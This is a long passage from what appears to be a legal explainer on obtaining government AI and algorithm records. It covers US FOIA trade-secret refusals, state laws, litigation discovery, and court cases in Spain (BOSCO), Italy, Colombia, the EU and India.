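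Many offices use AI as a hosted service, which runs on the supplier's computers and which staff reach through a browser. The office may never have had a copy of the model, and requesters can be unable to get even the office's own conversations with it. In 2023 a federal court found that the Interior Department did not control chats sent over Zoom, the video meeting service, and had no duty to obtain them. In 2021 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that officials' browsing histories were not agency records, partly because the agencies had never used them. An agency could try the same argument about chatbot logs that nobody has read, but it would be harder to defend for an answer that an official copied into a case file.

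In the United States, if a supplier keeps a model but the contract entitles the agency to a copy, that right alone does not make the file a record. The Supreme Court held in *Forsham v. Harris* in 1980 that the federal act covers records an agency has obtained, not those it could have obtained. But the act also covers records that a contractor keeps for an agency as part of managing the agency's records. In 1996, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., also treated a contractor's data tapes as agency records because the agency had supervised the work so closely. A department that commissions a custom model and directs its training might be in the same position, even if the file never leaves the supplier's servers.

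When a supplier sends an agency only a model's scores, the scores are records once staff put them in case files, but the model probably is not. In *Aguiar v. Drug Enforcement Administration* (2015), the federal district court in Washington, D.C. accepted that mapping software used at the requester's own criminal trial was not an agency record, because the agency neither possessed nor controlled it. A requester who is refused a model on these grounds can still ask for the scores, any reasons the supplier sends with them, and the instructions to staff.

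Other laws reach further. The UK act covers information that someone else holds on a public authority's behalf. Georgia's Supreme Court ruled unanimously that requesters can write directly to private contractors who work for public bodies (WABE, *Georgia Supreme Court rules Open Records Act applies to private contractors*). Kentucky's Supreme Court went the other way on a related question in April 2026, ruling four to two that officials need not disclose public business on their private phones or email accounts (WVXU, *Kentucky Supreme Court rules officials can hide public business on personal devices*, 2026). Officials there probably wouldn't have to disclose work-related chatbot conversations on personal accounts either.

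### What the contract settles in advance

Both refusals often depend on terms that the office and supplier agreed before anyone made a request. The most important terms are about ownership. The Energy Department's contracts with Sandia made records produced under them government property, but allowed the company to ask for title to inventions and software that it planned to sell. The department let Sandia claim copyright in CLERVER in July 1993, five months before Gilmore's request. The *Gilmore* judge held that the technical documentation, which the government had owned from the start, stopped being an agency record at that point. An ownership clause can also help the requester, because the judge accepted that records the government owns by contract can be agency records wherever they are kept.

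Confidentiality clauses matter most where state law gives them effect. According to RCFP, New Jersey counts software as a trade secret if a public body obtained it under a licence that prohibits disclosure, so a sentence in the supplier's standard licence can decide the case. Florida's rule is better because it also requires the software to actually be a trade secret, which a supplier cannot achieve just by drafting. Bloch-Wehba argues that access law calls into question purchases whose terms shield suppliers from scrutiny altogether. Iowa bars public bodies from acquiring a data system that would impair their ability to let people examine and copy public records.

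In other clauses, governments promise to warn the company about records requests. When cities competed for Amazon's second headquarters in 2018, Virginia promised the company at least two days' notice of any request about it and agreed to limit disclosure as far as the law allowed. New York City's development corporation offered enough notice for Amazon to seek a court order. Stewart and Sanders (2019), in *Secrecy, Inc*, treat these promises as part of a wider trend of governments helping companies avoid scrutiny. Notice alone is hard to object to, since many laws require consultation anyway. Promising to limit disclosure is worse, because the office commits to the company's side before seeing the request.

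Recent buying rules cover access more fully, though mainly the buyer's own. Under OMB's April 2025 memorandum on buying AI, US federal agencies are to settle intellectual property rights in the contract, avoid dependence on one supplier and keep the ability to monitor how a system performs. The EU's voluntary model clauses for buying high-risk AI focus on inspection. They give the public buyer a right to audit and require the supplier to provide technical documentation, but leave intellectual property to the rest of the contract. The documentation is more useful to a requester because the office will have it on file, whereas an audit right produces nothing to request until it is used. In 2018 a US federal court declined to make the Agriculture Department use its authority to audit a company's records, reasoning that this would compel the agency to create a record. If an office does carry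 out an audit, it should have a report, which a requester can ask for by name.

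## Trade secret refusals in the United States

A US agency that acknowledges holding an AI system's code or test results can still use Exemption 4 of the federal Freedom of Information Act to withhold them. The exemption covers trade secrets, as well as commercial or financial information that the agency obtained from a person and that is "privileged or confidential". Privilege mostly concerns lawyers' advice, so disputes over AI systems will usually depend on the other conditions. The agency has to prove these in court, so a requester should look for the one it has the weakest evidence for.

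### Trade secrets and commercial information

Until 1983, US courts treated almost any information that gave a company a competitive advantage as a trade secret. That year the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, narrowed the term in *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. FDA*. According to the Department of Justice guide, the court's definition covers only a formula, plan, device or process that has commercial value, that a business keeps secret and that it uses to make or process goods for sale. The secret must also result from innovation or substantial effort and relate directly to the production process. In 2001 the same court refused to treat the features and performance of airbags as trade secrets, because they described the finished product and not how companies make it.

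The definition suits factories better than software, but judges have not confined it to physical processes. In August 2026 a federal trial court let the Agriculture Department withhold Tyson Foods' supporting papers for a carbon-related claim, which the company wanted to use to label beef as climate-friendly. According to LAW.co's *Environmental Working Group v. Food Safety and Inspection Service* (2026), the papers included an accounting methodology, and the court accepted that they were protected both as trade secrets and as confidential commercial information. If an accounting method can be a trade secret, a method of scoring people probably can be too.

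Information that is not a trade secret must be commercial or financial before the exemption can apply. Courts used to accept easily that information met this requirement. The D.C. Circuit (2023) tightened it in a case where the Bureau of Prisons had withheld anything that could identify the companies supplying its execution drug. The court held that information must be commercial in itself, and that it does not qualify merely because its release would have commercial consequences.

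The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, went further in *Center for Investigative Reporting v. United States Department of Labor* (2025). A newsroom had asked for reports in which federal contractors listed their employees by job category, sex and race. The judges defined commercial information as information that is made to be bought and sold, or that describes an exchange of goods or services for profit. The Labor Department argued that staff numbers reveal how much a contractor can produce. The judges replied that the number of guards at the security company Allied Universal revealed neither their hours nor their wages, so it did not show how much the company sold or earned. They ordered the reports released. The government did not seek reconsideration, and the ruling became final on 29 December 2025, although Mitchell (2026) noted in *Ninth Circuit Decision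 On EEO-1 Reports Is In* that other issues remained before the trial court.

This ruling will not make a commercial fraud model public, because the company makes the model to sell. It could help someone who wants to know how many people a supplier employs to check the model's alerts. Outcomes are harder to predict for records of a supplier's internal compliance work. A New York judge found in 2021 that Volkswagen's compliance programme was not commercial information, but judges in Washington have reached the opposite conclusion about other companies.

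The information must also come from a "person", which includes companies and state governments but not federal agencies. An agency's own analysis therefore falls outside the exemption, but its summary of a company's figures may be covered. Courts have applied this rule inconsistently. In 1969 a court held that the Veterans Administration's tests of hearing aids were not information obtained from a person, because government staff had performed them on government equipment. In 2004 the Ninth Circuit protected government inspectors' observations of the weight, colour and sugar content of a company's raisins. Because both cases involved officials testing a company's product, a requester seeking an agency's tests of an AI system can cite the 1969 case, but the agency will probably cite the 2004 one.

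### What "confidential" means since 2019

For 45 years, whether information was confidential depended largely on the harm its release would cause. In *National Parks & Conservation Association v. Morton* (1974), the D.C. Circuit held that information was confidential if its release would make it harder for the government to obtain such information in the future, or would substantially harm the supplier's competitive position. In 1992, the court limited that test to information that companies had to provide. Information they gave voluntarily was confidential if they did not customarily publish it.

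The Supreme Court rejected the competitive-harm test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Agriculture Department how much money each shop received through the food stamp programme. The department released the shops' names and addresses but withheld the amounts. Lower courts applied the test and ruled for the newspaper, and a grocery trade group took the case to the Supreme Court. The justices held that "confidential" meant private or secret when Congress passed the act in 1966, and that the word did not require substantial competitive harm.

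Information now counts as confidential at least when its owner "customarily and actually" keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. The first condition is always required. The Supreme Court did not decide whether the second is too, and lower courts disagree.

The change affects what evidence a supplier needs. Before 2019, a company defending an unpublished accuracy report had to explain who its competitors were and how the report would help them. Now it can begin by describing who may open the file, whether staff sign confidentiality agreements, and how it marks its documents. This is much easier to prove, since nearly every software company takes some of these precautions.

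Courts still expect trade secret claims to be supported by sworn statements with specific facts, and they have rejected unsworn objection letters as hearsay. In 2022 a judge refused to rely on the Agriculture Department's impression of how an industry viewed the information, because the department needed evidence from the information's owners. Publication can also defeat a claim. In a 2021 case, businesses could not call their street addresses confidential when the addresses were on their websites. A requester should therefore search a supplier's brochures, conference talks and bids to other governments for the same material. A patent that describes the technology only in general terms may not be enough to defeat a claim.

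Several courts have also found that companies could not claim confidentiality after an agency had told them it might publish what they submitted. An agency that puts such a notice in its tender for an AI system could prevent the supplier from later using confidentiality, its best argument, to oppose the release of accuracy tests.

### The 2016 rule on foreseeable harm

A rule adopted three years before *Argus Leader* lets an agency invoke an exemption only if it foresees harm to an interest that the exemption protects, or if another law forbids release. The Supreme Court did not interpret this rule in *Argus Leader*, so courts have had to decide what harm means for business information.

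Courts have interpreted the foreseeable harm rule in two main ways. In 2019, a federal judge in northern California reasoned that release always destroys the private nature of information, and that this loss is itself the harm. On that reading, the rule adds nothing. A judge in Washington, D.C. required an explanation of how release would cause genuine harm to the supplier's economic or business interests, and acknowledged that this partly replaced the test the Supreme Court had just rejected.

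The Second Circuit (2022), the federal appeals court in New York, took the second approach in a case brought by Charles Seife, a science journalist who wanted drug trial records. It held that the interests in question are the supplier's commercial or financial ones, and it upheld the redactions because the agency had shown harm to those interests. According to Crowell's *Second Circuit Holds FOIA Exemption 4 Still Requires Showing of Competitive Harm*, the harm need not be substantial, which makes the standard more favorable to suppliers than the 1974 standard.

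The most detailed recent application is *Energy and Policy Institute v. Tennessee Valley Authority* (2026), decided on 8 May by the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Tennessee, Kentucky, Ohio and Michigan. The institute, a watchdog, wanted records of the federal power company's dealings with two industry groups run by a law firm, and a copy of the company's insurance policy. The trial judge had upheld the refusals and, according to Blutstein (2024) in *Court opinion issued Oct. 21, 2024*, said the government did not need a "detailed forecast of every possible harm".

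The appeals court let the power company withhold the law firm's client lists and the legal updates that the firm sold. It also protected the insurance policy, even though it had lapsed, because old risk pricing could still help a competitor enter the market. But the company had to release emails about scheduling a meeting, choosing a group's name and using the firm's messaging platform, because the court found no explanation of how releasing them could cause harm. The court also rejected the company's decision to withhold the name of the insurer's negotiator, which the company's lawyer could defend only by saying that "the submitter said it was confidential commercial information".

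Based on the ruling, people requesting AI records can ask an agency exactly how a competitor would use a particular document. The agency can answer easily for source code, but it will struggle to do so for an email in which officials decide when to begin staff training on the model.

### Suppliers' objections and lawsuits

Agencies depend on suppliers for much of this evidence, so a supplier's reply to a records request matters a great deal. In the contractor workforce case, the Labor Department notified the companies, released the reports of those that did not object, and withheld 16,755 reports submitted by 4,141 companies that did. Objecting takes a company little effort, and the agency then has to decide whether to defend the objection in court.

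Suppliers sometimes drop their objections after a lawsuit begins. While the Tennessee power company was preparing its Vaughn index, which describes each withheld record and the exemption claimed for it, the law firm dropped its objection to some documents, and the power company released them. The appeals court held that the institute was eligible for legal fees for this part of the case because the decision to release was voluntary, even though the firm had prompted it. Requesters who cannot sue can still ask the agency to consult the supplier again about a shorter list of documents.

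A supplier that fails to persuade an agency to withhold its information can sue to stop the release, in what is called a reverse-FOIA suit. The Supreme Court allowed such suits in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), and the Department of Justice's *OIP Guidance* describes them as claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for challenging agency decisions. Because Exemption 4 permits an agency to withhold information but does not require it to, the supplier needs another law that forbids release. This is usually the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose business information without legal authority.

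The Trade Secrets Act also complicates the rule on foreseeable harm, because an agency does not have to show harm if the act forbids release. Before 2019, the D.C. Circuit held that the act covered at least everything in Exemption 4. *Argus Leader* then enlarged the exemption, and courts have not settled whether the act, which is a criminal law, now covers the added information too. An official who releases too much risks prosecution, but if an official withholds too much and the requester wins in court, the government, not the official, pays any legal fees. This helps explain why officials often side with the supplier.

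### One request, five records

Suppose a federal benefits agency buys a model that ranks claims by fraud risk. The supplier trained it on the agency's old case files, marked its own files confidential and made its staff sign confidentiality agreements. The agency set the score above which an investigator opens a case. A journalist asks for five records.

The total price is probably public already, because the government publishes most contract awards online, and public information cannot be confidential. The dispute will be over unit prices and licence terms. According to the Department of Justice's summary of *S. Env't L. Ctr. v. TVA* (2023), a trial court judge accepted that rates, terms and pricing were commercial information and let the agency withhold them. The journalist's best reply comes from a 2016 New York case about immigration detention contracts, in which the judge held that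 the government had not obtained the terms from the contractors because it had negotiated and agreed to them. Other courts have disagreed where the terms would reveal a company's own calculations. The journalist will probably get the total and some of the terms.

Under the reasoning of the airbag case, the error rates in the accuracy report are not a trade secret, because they describe how a product performs. They are probably commercial, since the D.C. Circuit has treated records of products' safety as commercial. Who ran the test then matters a great deal. If agency staff tested the model on the agency's own cases, the journalist can argue that the results never came from the supplier. If the supplier ran the test, it will say that competitors would quote the errors to its customers. Embarrassment alone is not commercial harm, but lost sales might be, and the Second Circuit does not require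 the harm to be substantial. The accuracy report is the record most worth a lawsuit, because the journalist has a real chance of winning and the public would learn how often the model is wrong.

Two rulings on ingredients suggest that a list of a model's input variables is not a trade secret, but that a list with the weight of each variable may be. In 1996 a court in Washington held that the names of inert ingredients in pesticides were not trade secrets, because they did not reveal the formula. In 2016 a court in New York protected the quantities of menthol in each brand of cigarettes. The journalist can also argue that many of the variables are fields in the agency's own database, because the supplier trained the model on the agency's files. An agency cannot easily claim that it obtained the names of its own fields from a company. It may still make a separate law enforcement argument, that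 claimants would use the list to cheat.

The agency will probably succeed in withholding most of the code. The code is secret and valuable, the supplier wrote it to make a product, and a competitor could use it at once. The journalist should ask for the separable parts, namely the scripts that agency staff wrote to prepare the data and the names of any public software packages the supplier used.

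The model file is the hardest record to obtain, because the supplier has the strongest grounds to fear copying. A model that the supplier trained on the agency's data still counts as the supplier's information, since courts have treated information that an outside company compiles under government direction as coming from the company. If agency staff retrain the model themselves, the new weights are government information, which Exemption 4 does not cover, although another exemption gives the government limited protection for its own commercial information. The cut-off score is the agency's own information in either case. Waiting for the agency to retire the model may not help, because courts have protected blueprints of an aircraft first built in 1935.

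No federal appeals court appears to have applied Exemption 4 to a trained model. In October 2026, a trial court in Washington ruled partly for each side in a suit for the tax agency's "data cards", documents that describe its AI models. The Department of Justice's *Court Decisions Overview* lists the law enforcement exemption, not Exemption 4, as the one in dispute. Disputes over government AI records do not always concern a supplier's confidential information, even when there is a supplier.

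### Refusals under state law

In *Argus Leader*, the Supreme Court interpreted the federal act, so states can keep a stricter test for withholding records. New York's law protects a company's records only if release would cause substantial injury to its competitive position, which is close to the standard the Court rejected.

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, used New York's Freedom of Information Law in June 2016 to ask the New York Police Department about predictive policing, software that forecasts where crimes will occur. The department had tried products from several companies and then built its own. It refused the request, partly because it said release would reveal suppliers' trade secrets, and the center sued. In *Brennan Center for Justice v. New York City Police Department*, a state trial judge ordered the department in December 2017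 to release correspondence with the companies about the trials, summaries of the trial results, and the system's past predictions once they were at least six months old. The delay addressed the department's concern that recent predictions would show where it planned to send officers.

The order shows why requesters should ask for more than the algorithm. Correspondence and trial results let the public ask whether the software worked and why the department preferred its own software, but would not let a competitor copy a product. The case took eighteen months from request to order, even with lawyers from a well-resourced institute.

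In 2021 the city of The Dalles, Oregon, refused to tell *The Oregonian* how much water Google's data centres used, claiming the figure was a trade secret. The county's district attorney ordered release, and the city sued the newspaper to prevent it. The city gave up in December 2022 and released the figures, which showed that Google used more than a quarter of the city's water. Baranetsky (2024), in *Corporate Secrecy and a Due Process Right to Access*, cites the city's claim as an example of how companies have come to control public information. The episode also shows that even a weak trade secret claim can delay release by more than a year.

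States also differ in how readily they let a company block release. When a requester sought the quarterly reports that Uber and Lyft filed with Seattle, which showed rides by postal code, the companies sued to keep them secret. The Washington Supreme Court held in 2018 that a trade secret finding was not enough for an injunction. The companies also had to show that release was clearly not in the public interest and would cause them substantial and irreparable damage. Federal law does not require this second showing.

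### Access through a lawsuit about the decision

People harmed by an AI system can also challenge the resulting decision in court and seek information about the system through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must give the other relevant evidence. Trade secret status does not automatically block discovery. The judge can order disclosure under a protective order, which limits who may see the material and what they may do with it.

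Houston's school district scored teachers on their estimated effect on pupils' test results and treated low scores as grounds for dismissal. A private company, SAS, calculated the scores and kept its software and algorithms secret from both the teachers and the district. The teachers' union sued. Its expert received far more access to the code than any teacher could have had, but still could not reproduce the scores. The district admitted that it did not check them.

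In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge let teachers take to trial their claim that the district's use of SAS's teacher evaluation scores violated due process, the constitutional right to fair procedures. A teacher who cannot verify a score has no meaningful way to contest it. The judge did not order SAS to disclose its trade secrets, because if secrecy made fair procedures impossible, the remedy was for the district to drop the policy. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

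Idaho cut the care budgets of adults with developmental disabilities and at first refused to explain how, calling its formula a trade secret. A lawsuit forced the state to disclose the formula, and the plaintiffs' experts found serious statistical flaws in it. A federal judge ruled in 2016 that the state's budget tool was arbitrary and violated due process. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court also ordered that the defence in a murder case be given access, under a protective order, to a company's source code for TrueAllele, a program that interprets DNA evidence.

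Bloch-Wehba finds the same pattern in cases on health care, welfare and criminal justice, where litigants have repeatedly obtained key information about how automated systems work. Through discovery, they can get material that Exemption 4 would almost certainly protect, because the judge can weigh the need for it and control its use. But discovery has serious limits for journalists. Someone must have suffered harm, found a lawyer and sued, and a protective order may keep the code from everyone except a few experts. Cases also settle before the evidence becomes public. Bloch-Wehba points out that anyone can make a records request, so the burden of challenging secrecy does not have to fall on litigants, who are often poor.

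### Investment and public reasons

Suppliers argue that releasing a model destroys the value of their product. A competitor with a factory's blueprint must still pay to build the factory, but a copied model file works immediately. The Department of Justice's *Protecting Intrinsic Commercial Value* (1985) addressed a version of this concern for records that are valuable in themselves and whose owners could lose that value through a records request. Suppliers can also argue that secrecy benefits the public, because companies that expect to lose their products will charge more or stop bidding for government work. The case for secrecy is stronger for the most advanced general-purpose models, which cost far more to train.

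Critics reply that a government owes reasons to anyone whose job or benefit it takes away, even when it buys the decision from a company. Baranetsky, general counsel of the newsroom that won the contractor workforce case, wants courts to recognise people's constitutional right to records that government contractors hold about them. She accepts that companies would keep enough control over trade secrets to encourage investment. Others propose narrower changes. *Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets*, an essay in the *Michigan Law Review*, argues that *Argus Leader* made it easier for firms to hide damaging information, and that two later appeals court rulings show how judges can limit the effect without new legislation. Ronald Capaldi, whose work is described in the Brechner Freedom of Information Project's *Study* (2025), wants the exemption clarified so that agencies cannot use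 it to hide how contractors' AI handles records requests.

The Houston teachers needed the district to stop dismissing people over numbers that nobody outside SAS could check. The district could do this without SAS publishing its software, so the supplier's argument about copying is not a reason to deny the teachers a remedy. That remedy protects the company's investment and leaves the consequences of secrecy with the public body that agreed to it, which can ask for verifiable results before it signs the next contract.

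## Trade secret and copyright refusals in Europe, Colombia and India

Unlike US federal judges, judges in Spain, Colombia and the EU courts weigh secrecy against the public's interest in the record. An office there may therefore have to release a program even after proving that it has a valid right in it.

European offices also refuse requests on copyright grounds. Copyright restricts copying and distributing a work, even if it is not secret. A government can own the copyright in software its own staff wrote, so it can refuse a request even when there is no supplier to protect. Spain's energy ministry did this in a case that lasted seven years.

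### The electricity discount program

Spain gives vulnerable households a discount on their electricity bills, the *bono social*. The discount is 35 percent for vulnerable customers and 50 percent for severely vulnerable ones, according to the Supreme Court's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), the judgment that ended the case. The income limit depends on household size and can rise if, for example, a member has a disability. Large families and some pensioners qualify whatever their income.

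Since November 2017 the ministry has checked applications with a program called BOSCO. The electricity company enters the applicant's details, and BOSCO checks them against government data, including tax and social security records, and returns a green or red flag. The company must follow the result and generally receives no reasons for a red flag, so it has none to give the applicant. An applicant who disagrees can complain to the consumer protection services.

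BOSCO applies fixed rules and does not learn from data. Tahirí Moreno (2025), in *La transparencia algorítmica en la Administración Pública*, points out that BOSCO falls outside the EU's legal definition of an AI system. The case still matters for AI because an office could raise the ministry's objections to the release of almost any software.

Civio, a Spanish nonprofit newsroom that also litigates for access to records, began looking into the discount because so few people received it. Its *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) reported that 1.1 million of 5.5 million potential beneficiaries were getting the discount, although the government had expected 2.5 million. Civio blamed a complicated procedure, faults in BOSCO and a lack of information about rejections.

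On 17 September 2018 Civio asked the ministry for BOSCO's technical specification, the results of testing it against that specification, the source code then in use, and any other deliverable that explained how it worked. The ministry did not answer in time, which counts as a refusal in Spain. Civio complained to the Transparency Council, the public body that reviews such refusals.

The ministry gave its reasons only then. It argued that source code was not public information, because the transparency act covers "contents or documents" and a program is neither. It also claimed that releasing the code would endanger national security, public security and applicants' personal data, and let others replicate software that belonged to the state. The ministry saw no overriding interest in disclosure and said it could not release any part separately.

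On 18 February 2019, the Council ordered the ministry to hand over everything except the source code within ten working days. It rejected the security objections because the ministry had barely argued them, and it saw no threat to privacy, since a specification contains no applicants' data and test results need only contain statistics. The Council accepted that copyright protected the code, because treaties and EU law treat programs as literary works, but held that it did not cover the specification or the test results.

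The ministry released a functional analysis, which describes what BOSCO does and how, and a set of test cases, which list possible applicant situations and BOSCO's response to each. Civio used these documents to show that BOSCO made errors, which it reported to the government. Civio told the court that BOSCO denied the discount to widows and asked large families for a form of consent that the rules did not require. Documents like these can reveal mistakes without a dispute over access to code.

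### Two defeats

Civio went to court in June 2019 for the source code. The ministry's main evidence was a report by a senior technology official at the industry ministry, whose unit runs BOSCO. The official warned that attackers could search the code for a zero-day vulnerability, a flaw unknown to the system's defenders, and might then reach records of applicants' incomes, disabilities or experience of gender violence. Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024) notes that the official also feared use of the ministry's computers "for other purposes, such as cryptocurrency mining". Spain's National Cryptologic Centre, a government cybersecurity body, added that disclosing source code makes any program's vulnerabilities more severe.

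On 30 December 2021 a judge in Madrid ruled for the ministry on grounds of copyright, security and several other exemptions. The judge reasoned that an official body, not a program, decides who gets the discount, and that anyone who disagrees can challenge the decision. The judge also found that the papers Civio already had were enough to show how BOSCO worked. Civio's fallback request, for only the part of the code that makes the decision, was rejected because Civio had not raised it until its closing submissions.

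On 30 April 2024, the National Court upheld the ruling on appeal. It held that copyright alone justified the refusal and that Civio had not disproved the official's report. Civio replied that the code should not contain the passwords BOSCO uses to reach other databases, so reading it would not give anyone access to them. After the two defeats, Civio owed €3,500 of the state's costs.

By then the Transparency Council had changed its position. It was ordering offices to release algorithms in other cases, and it withdrew as an opponent of Civio's appeal to the Supreme Court. Carme Artigas had said publicly, while secretary of state responsible for digital policy, that releasing the code would not breach data protection or intellectual property. The government had also published the code of Radar COVID, its contact-tracing app, while fighting to keep BOSCO's code secret.

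### How the Supreme Court weighed copyright and security

The Supreme Court heard the case in July 2025 and ruled for Civio on 11 September, though it rejected some of Civio's arguments. It held that a ministry may raise new exemptions in court, even ones that the Transparency Council has not accepted. Spanish requesters may therefore face objections that were not in the first refusal letter.

Spanish law denies copyright to legislation and official acts, and Civio argued that this covered BOSCO because it was in effect a regulation translated into computer language. The court rejected this argument too, considering BOSCO a tool for applying the rules, not a rule itself. Civio conceded at the hearing that copyright applied.

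The ministry still lost on copyright, because Spanish law requires an office that invokes an exemption to justify it and weigh it against the interest in access. The risk of misuse of the code was not enough by itself. In Civio's favor, the court considered BOSCO's effect on the rights of poor households and the need to check that the code matched the regulations. It gave particular weight to the lack of reasons given for a refusal and the absence of an independent authority that checked such programs.

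The judges reasoned that copyright exists to reward authors and let them recover their investment. These purposes had much less force in the ministry's case, because the state had created BOSCO to comply with electricity regulations and did not depend on selling it. The judges added that conditions such as a ban on circulating the code, a signed promise of limited use, or a duty of confidentiality could reduce any remaining risk.

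The security exemption was harder for Civio to overcome because the Supreme Court could not reopen the lower courts' finding that disclosure carried a risk. It could review their conclusion from that finding, however, and it ruled that they had not weighed the risk against anything. The National Cryptologic Centre had said that every program carried this risk. If the risk alone justified refusal, the exemption would cover all source code, but the legislature had not made the exemption absolute.

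The judges thought that publication could also strengthen security, because it gives officials a reason to be more careful and lets independent experts find flaws early. BOSCO's code contained no personal data. The government had not described the security risk precisely, and any risk was limited to one narrow program, which the state's own lawyers called auxiliary, but an undetected error would be repeated across many applications. The court did not rule out refusals on security grounds, so a ministry that can describe a specific attack on a particular system would have a stronger case.

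The court annulled the earlier decisions and ordered the state to give Civio the source code, with each side paying its own costs. The judges had mentioned confidentiality conditions as a way to limit harm, but their order contains none. Under a confidentiality agreement, a newsroom could inspect code but might be unable to publish the lines that proved an error. Civio's *This is the landmark ruling that sets a new standard* provides a full English translation of the ruling, which requesters in other countries can cite.

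Tahirí Moreno argues that the court made a basic factual mistake, because nobody needs the source code to check whether BOSCO applies the rules correctly. The errors that Civio found in the design papers partly support this. But those papers describe what the program is supposed to do, so they would not show coding mistakes. Outsiders could look for such mistakes by running invented applicants through BOSCO, but the ministry built it for electricity companies, not the public. Without that access, the court seems right that only the code allows an exact check.

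Tahirí Moreno's argument about the ruling's reach is better supported. The ruling directly affects only BOSCO, although other courts may adopt its reasoning. A day before the judgment, the Supreme Court agreed to hear a similar appeal, in which the Transparency Council itself wants the code that the Madrid region uses to draw the members of its civil service examination panels.

### Waiting for the code

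According to Civio, the government had still not handed over the code at the end of 2025, and Civio made enforcing the judgment one of its goals for 2026. The government had probably still not complied by 30 August 2026, almost a year after it lost. Civio would almost certainly have publicised a delivery, but it had announced none on its *News* page by that date. Its *Towards transparency of automated decisions*, which collects the case documents for others to reuse, included no source code that month.

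Public bodies have resisted disclosure in many cases besides BOSCO. Civio counted 324 transparency rulings disregarded by central government between 2015 and March 2025, and 942 by regional and local bodies. *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, 2026) describes Civio's next step, a €25,000 project to file new requests that cite the BOSCO judgment. Its targets include algorithms in social security and the public employment services. Civio plans to record the arguments that offices use to resist and to take two or three refusals to court.

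### Teachers' postings in Italy

Italian judges ordered a ministry to release source code eight years before the Spanish judgment. In 2016 Italy's education ministry used a program to assign teachers to schools. Many teachers complained that it had sent them far from home while lower-ranked colleagues got the places they wanted. A teachers' union asked for the code. The ministry supplied a description of the algorithm but refused to release the code, partly on intellectual property grounds.

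In judgment 3769 of March 2017, the administrative court for the Lazio region ordered the ministry to hand over the code. The judges treated the program as an administrative act in electronic form because it determined the postings. The Spanish Supreme Court later rejected a similar argument. The Lazio judges also held that copyright did not prevent access, since a union that reads and copies code to defend its members is not exploiting the work commercially. The union relied on a 1990 law that gives access to people with a direct interest in a document, so a journalist without such an interest could not have relied on it.

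Teachers also challenged the postings themselves, and some of those cases reached the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court. In judgment 2270 of April 2019, it held that people must be able to know how an algorithm that decides their case works, including who wrote it, how it reaches a decision and which data it treats as relevant. In judgment 8472 of December 2019, it rejected suppliers' claims to secrecy more directly than all but a few courts have. It reasoned that companies that supply software for the exercise of public authority accept the transparency that comes with it, and so cannot rely on confidentiality to keep the software's workings from the people it affects.

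### Colombia's CoronApp

CoronApp was the Colombian government's app for tracking Covid-19. Juan Carlos Upegui, a legal researcher, asked for its source code, and the agency responsible for it refused. Upegui then brought a *tutela*, a fast-track complaint about a breach of constitutional rights, and lost in the lower courts.

The Constitutional Court ruled for Upegui in judgment T-067 of 2025. Colombia's 2014 transparency law requires an office that withholds information to prove that release would cause present, probable and specific harm that outweighs the public interest. The court found that the agency had not proved this, and it treated the transparency of government algorithms as part of the constitutional right to information. The Colombian court and the Spanish court in the BOSCO case ruled within seven months of each other, under different laws, and both found that a general warning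 about possible harm did not justify secrecy.

### The iBorderCtrl "lie detector"

The EU courts gave companies more protection in a case about a research project. Between 2016 and 2019 the EU spent about €4.5 million on iBorderCtrl, which tested automated border checks. In one part, an animated border guard questioned travellers through a webcam while software analysed their facial movements for signs of deception. Patrick Breyer, a German politician and later a member of the European Parliament, asked the EU agency that managed the grant for the project's documents, including its ethical and legal assessments. The agency released some and withheld others to protect the commercial interests of the companies and universities in the project.

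The General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, ruled on Breyer's case (T-158/19) in December 2021. It found that the agency had ignored part of the request and withheld passages that revealed nothing commercially sensitive. It still let the agency keep the participants' methods and know-how secret. The judges accepted that the public has an interest in debating whether such technology is desirable and deserves public money, but held that the results the participants had to publish under the grant would serve that interest. The Court of Justice dismissed Breyer's appeal in September 2023 (C-135/22 P).

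The contrast with BOSCO arises partly because BOSCO was deciding real applications, whereas iBorderCtrl was a prototype. However, waiting for published results is a poor substitute for documents when the question is whether officials should have funded the research. The participants in such a project also choose much of what they publish. Under EU case law, requesters are also expected to identify a specific public interest that overrides the commercial one.

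### A supplier's rights in Telangana

The Indian state of Telangana uses software called Samagra Vedika to decide whether people qualify for welfare. It links records from different government databases that seem to describe the same person, and can flag someone as a car owner, for example. A private company, Posidex Technologies, supplied the matching software. The Reporters' Collective, an Indian newsroom, reported in Al Jazeera in January 2024 that Telangana had cancelled more than 1.8 million food ration cards between 2014 and 2019. After India's Supreme Court ordered new checks in 2022, officials reviewed about 206,000 cases and found that at least 15,000 households, about 7.5 percent, were eligible.

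The reporters asked for the source code under India's Right to Information Act. The state's information technology department refused because the company had rights over the software. The refusal stood, so the reporters had to document the errors through interviews, government records and court papers.

The Indian act did not require this outcome. It protects trade secrets and commercial confidence only where release would harm a third party's competitive position, and even then officials must disclose if a larger public interest warrants it. A separate section lets officials refuse a request that would infringe copyright, but only if someone other than the state owns the copyright. An Indian ministry could not have used that section to withhold a program like BOSCO, which the Spanish state owned. In Telangana the company owned the software, which gave the department an argument that the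 Spanish government did not have, and the department did not have to defend it before a judge.

### The right of the person scored

EU data protection law offers another way to learn how a private company's model works. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that the customer could not afford it. The customer demanded an explanation, and Dun & Bradstreet resisted, partly by claiming a trade secret.

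The Court of Justice ruled on the case on 27 February 2025 (C-203/22). The General Data Protection Regulation gives people subject to a fully automated decision with significant effects a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. The court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. A complicated formula would not be enough, because most people could not understand it. The company might satisfy the duty by telling the customer how much the result would have changed with different personal data.

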